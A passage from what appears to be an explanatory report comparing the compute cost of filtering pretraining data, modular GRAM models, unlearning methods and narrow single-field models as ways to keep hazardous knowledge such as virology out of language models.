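About 70 per cent of the filtering computation went into building the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. The computation needed to run it depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained. If the team had trained a model ten times as large on the same text, filtering's share of the computation would have been about a tenth as large.

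The number of operations understates the hardware a developer needs. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or

1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 chip-hours,

while training one model took about 15,632. If the chips were reserved throughout, filtering added about 18 per cent to the hardware time. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, filtering would cost about $11,500 and training about $62,500. Part of the difference probably arises because chips run a small classifier less efficiently than they train a large model, and because ordinary processors handle the word search. A developer could improve on both, so the figure is not a fixed price of filtering.

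Filtering takes much more additional computation for a developer who already has a finished general model, because the narrowed version needs a complete new pretraining run. UNDO takes 60 to 80 per cent as many training steps as that run, but saves at most about a fifth of the computation once the teacher model's computation is included. RMU needs far less computation but is much easier to reverse.

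GRAM's advantage over filtering in training computation also grows with the number of versions needed. GRAM produced Roland and colleagues' five capability profiles with a fifth of the computation that filtering took. For all 16 combinations of their four restricted subjects, it would take a sixteenth.

GRAM's fivefold saving in computation is relative to the alternative that needs the most computation. Adding low-rank adapters to one shared model took no more computation than GRAM, so a developer who has complete labels and doesn't need to combine subjects can save just as much with that simpler method.

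A single modular model also takes less space to store and serve than several separately filtered models. Five filtered models with 800 million parameters each contain 4 billion parameters in total. GRAM's four modules have about 49 million parameters each, so one model with all of them has about 1 billion. Each active module makes the MLP layers about a tenth larger, which slightly increases the compute needed to run the model. Roland and colleagues also expect building GRAM into a commercial training system to take considerable engineering work.

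### Models that keep only one field

All the narrowed language models discussed so far are still generalists with something missing. A narrow model in the stricter sense is competent in one field and little else, such as a programming assistant that knows no history, medicine or virology. Such a model might be cheaper to run than a generalist, and it might be easier to trust because it could not be misused in most of the ways a generalist can.

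Developers can train a useful single-field model from scratch, as they did with ESM-2. The largest of Maiwald and colleagues' versions learned only from protein sequences. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about a quarter of the computation used for O'Brien and colleagues' general language model. Such models are an established tool in biology. But proteins are an unusually favourable field, because there are tens of millions of sequences in a uniform notation and predicting a missing amino acid doesn't require English. ESM-2 can't follow written instructions or explain its predictions.

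Most fields make up only a small share of written text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 40 million tokens of virology that Roland and colleagues used would support a model with only 2 million parameters. That model would have to learn grammar, basic science and virology from the same small set of papers.

Roland and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they tested DEMix, an earlier design that gives every subject its own module but has no shared core. DEMix did badly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each module had to learn the basic structure of language separately. GRAM's shared core avoids this repetition. Training on several restricted subjects at once also seemed to make GRAM slightly better at the ones it kept, which suggests that training on one subject can improve performance on another, even if the two are unrelated.

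In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues report that a network sometimes has to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill within that range. They found this effect in a synthetic task where some skills build on others. Training on broad data lets the network learn the simpler skills first and then combine them, so it learns the difficult skill much faster.

A simplified example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a task has four steps, each with ten possible methods, and a learner can tell only whether its final answer is right. If it can practise only on complete problems, it may have to try 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. If it can also practise each step separately, it needs at most 4 × 10 = 40 trials. Neural networks face a similar difficulty when a partly correct solution brings no improvement, although they don't learn by trying combinations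 one at a time.

The result comes from an artificial task and applies only when skills depend on one another, so it doesn't show that every specialist model needs broad training. Broad training also doesn't have to cover every subject. A programming assistant may need arithmetic, logic and English, but probably not the history of the Crusades. A developer could in principle train only on the subjects a field depends on, but nobody has a reliable list of prerequisites for a complex skill, and experiments on grammar suggest that models learn some skills largely from text with no obvious connection to them.

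A developer could instead start with a general model and extract the wanted skill, for example by deleting every part of the network that the skill doesn't use. Michaud and colleagues, who also studied how to move skills from large general models into small specialised ones, found that a skill often isn't confined to a separate set of components that a developer can keep or delete. Deleting parts that seem irrelevant can therefore damage the skill, and keeping every part the skill uses can preserve other abilities too.

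To address this, they tried adding a term to the training objective that moves the wanted skill into separable components while the network unlearns the rest. GRAM applies a similar idea from the start of pretraining, but it separates out the subjects to be removed instead of the one to be kept.

Fine-tuning a general model on one field is the most familiar way to make a specialist, but it adds knowledge without removing much. Roland and colleagues tested this approach by training a base model on ordinary text and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each restricted subject. The copies did about as well in their subjects as models trained on both kinds of text from the start. The researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning, a common precaution against losing earlier abilities. The virology model kept all of the base model's general knowledge, so it was a specialist only by comparison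 with the other copies. The restricted text was a very small share of the total, and the researchers expect the two methods' results might diverge if it were larger.

These results broadly support the argument that removing one subject is cheap and keeping only one is expensive. The amount of text is part of the reason. Suppose the part of a model's loss that more training can reduce is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of text and the exponent is invented for illustration. Removing 8.4 per cent of the text, about as much as O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter did, raises that part of the loss by

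0.916^(−0.3) − 1 ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 per cent. Keeping only 1 per cent of the text multiplies it by 0.01^(−0.3), or about four. The calculation treats all text as equally useful for every subject, which exaggerates the cost of keeping one field. But it also leaves out the loss of prerequisite skills, which would make keeping only one field more expensive.

The argument has exceptions on both sides. Protein models lose little by specializing because their field has its own data and depends little on others. Removing medicine does a lot of damage to general performance because it makes up a large share of educational text and biology depends on it. The size of the subjects removed and how much subjects depend on each other probably predict the damage better than whether the developer removes one subject or all but one. Removing hazardous virology should do little damage, since it is a small subject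 and few others rely on it. Removing ordinary programming to prevent cyber attacks would do far more, because so much of what people want from a language model depends on it.

With current methods, the cheapest way for a provider to build a specialised service is therefore to train a general model on data that leaves out a few hazardous subjects, then fine-tune it for the job. A programming assistant made this way would still know about history and cooking. Removing those subjects too would cost more and could make it worse at programming, while doing little to reduce the harm it could cause.
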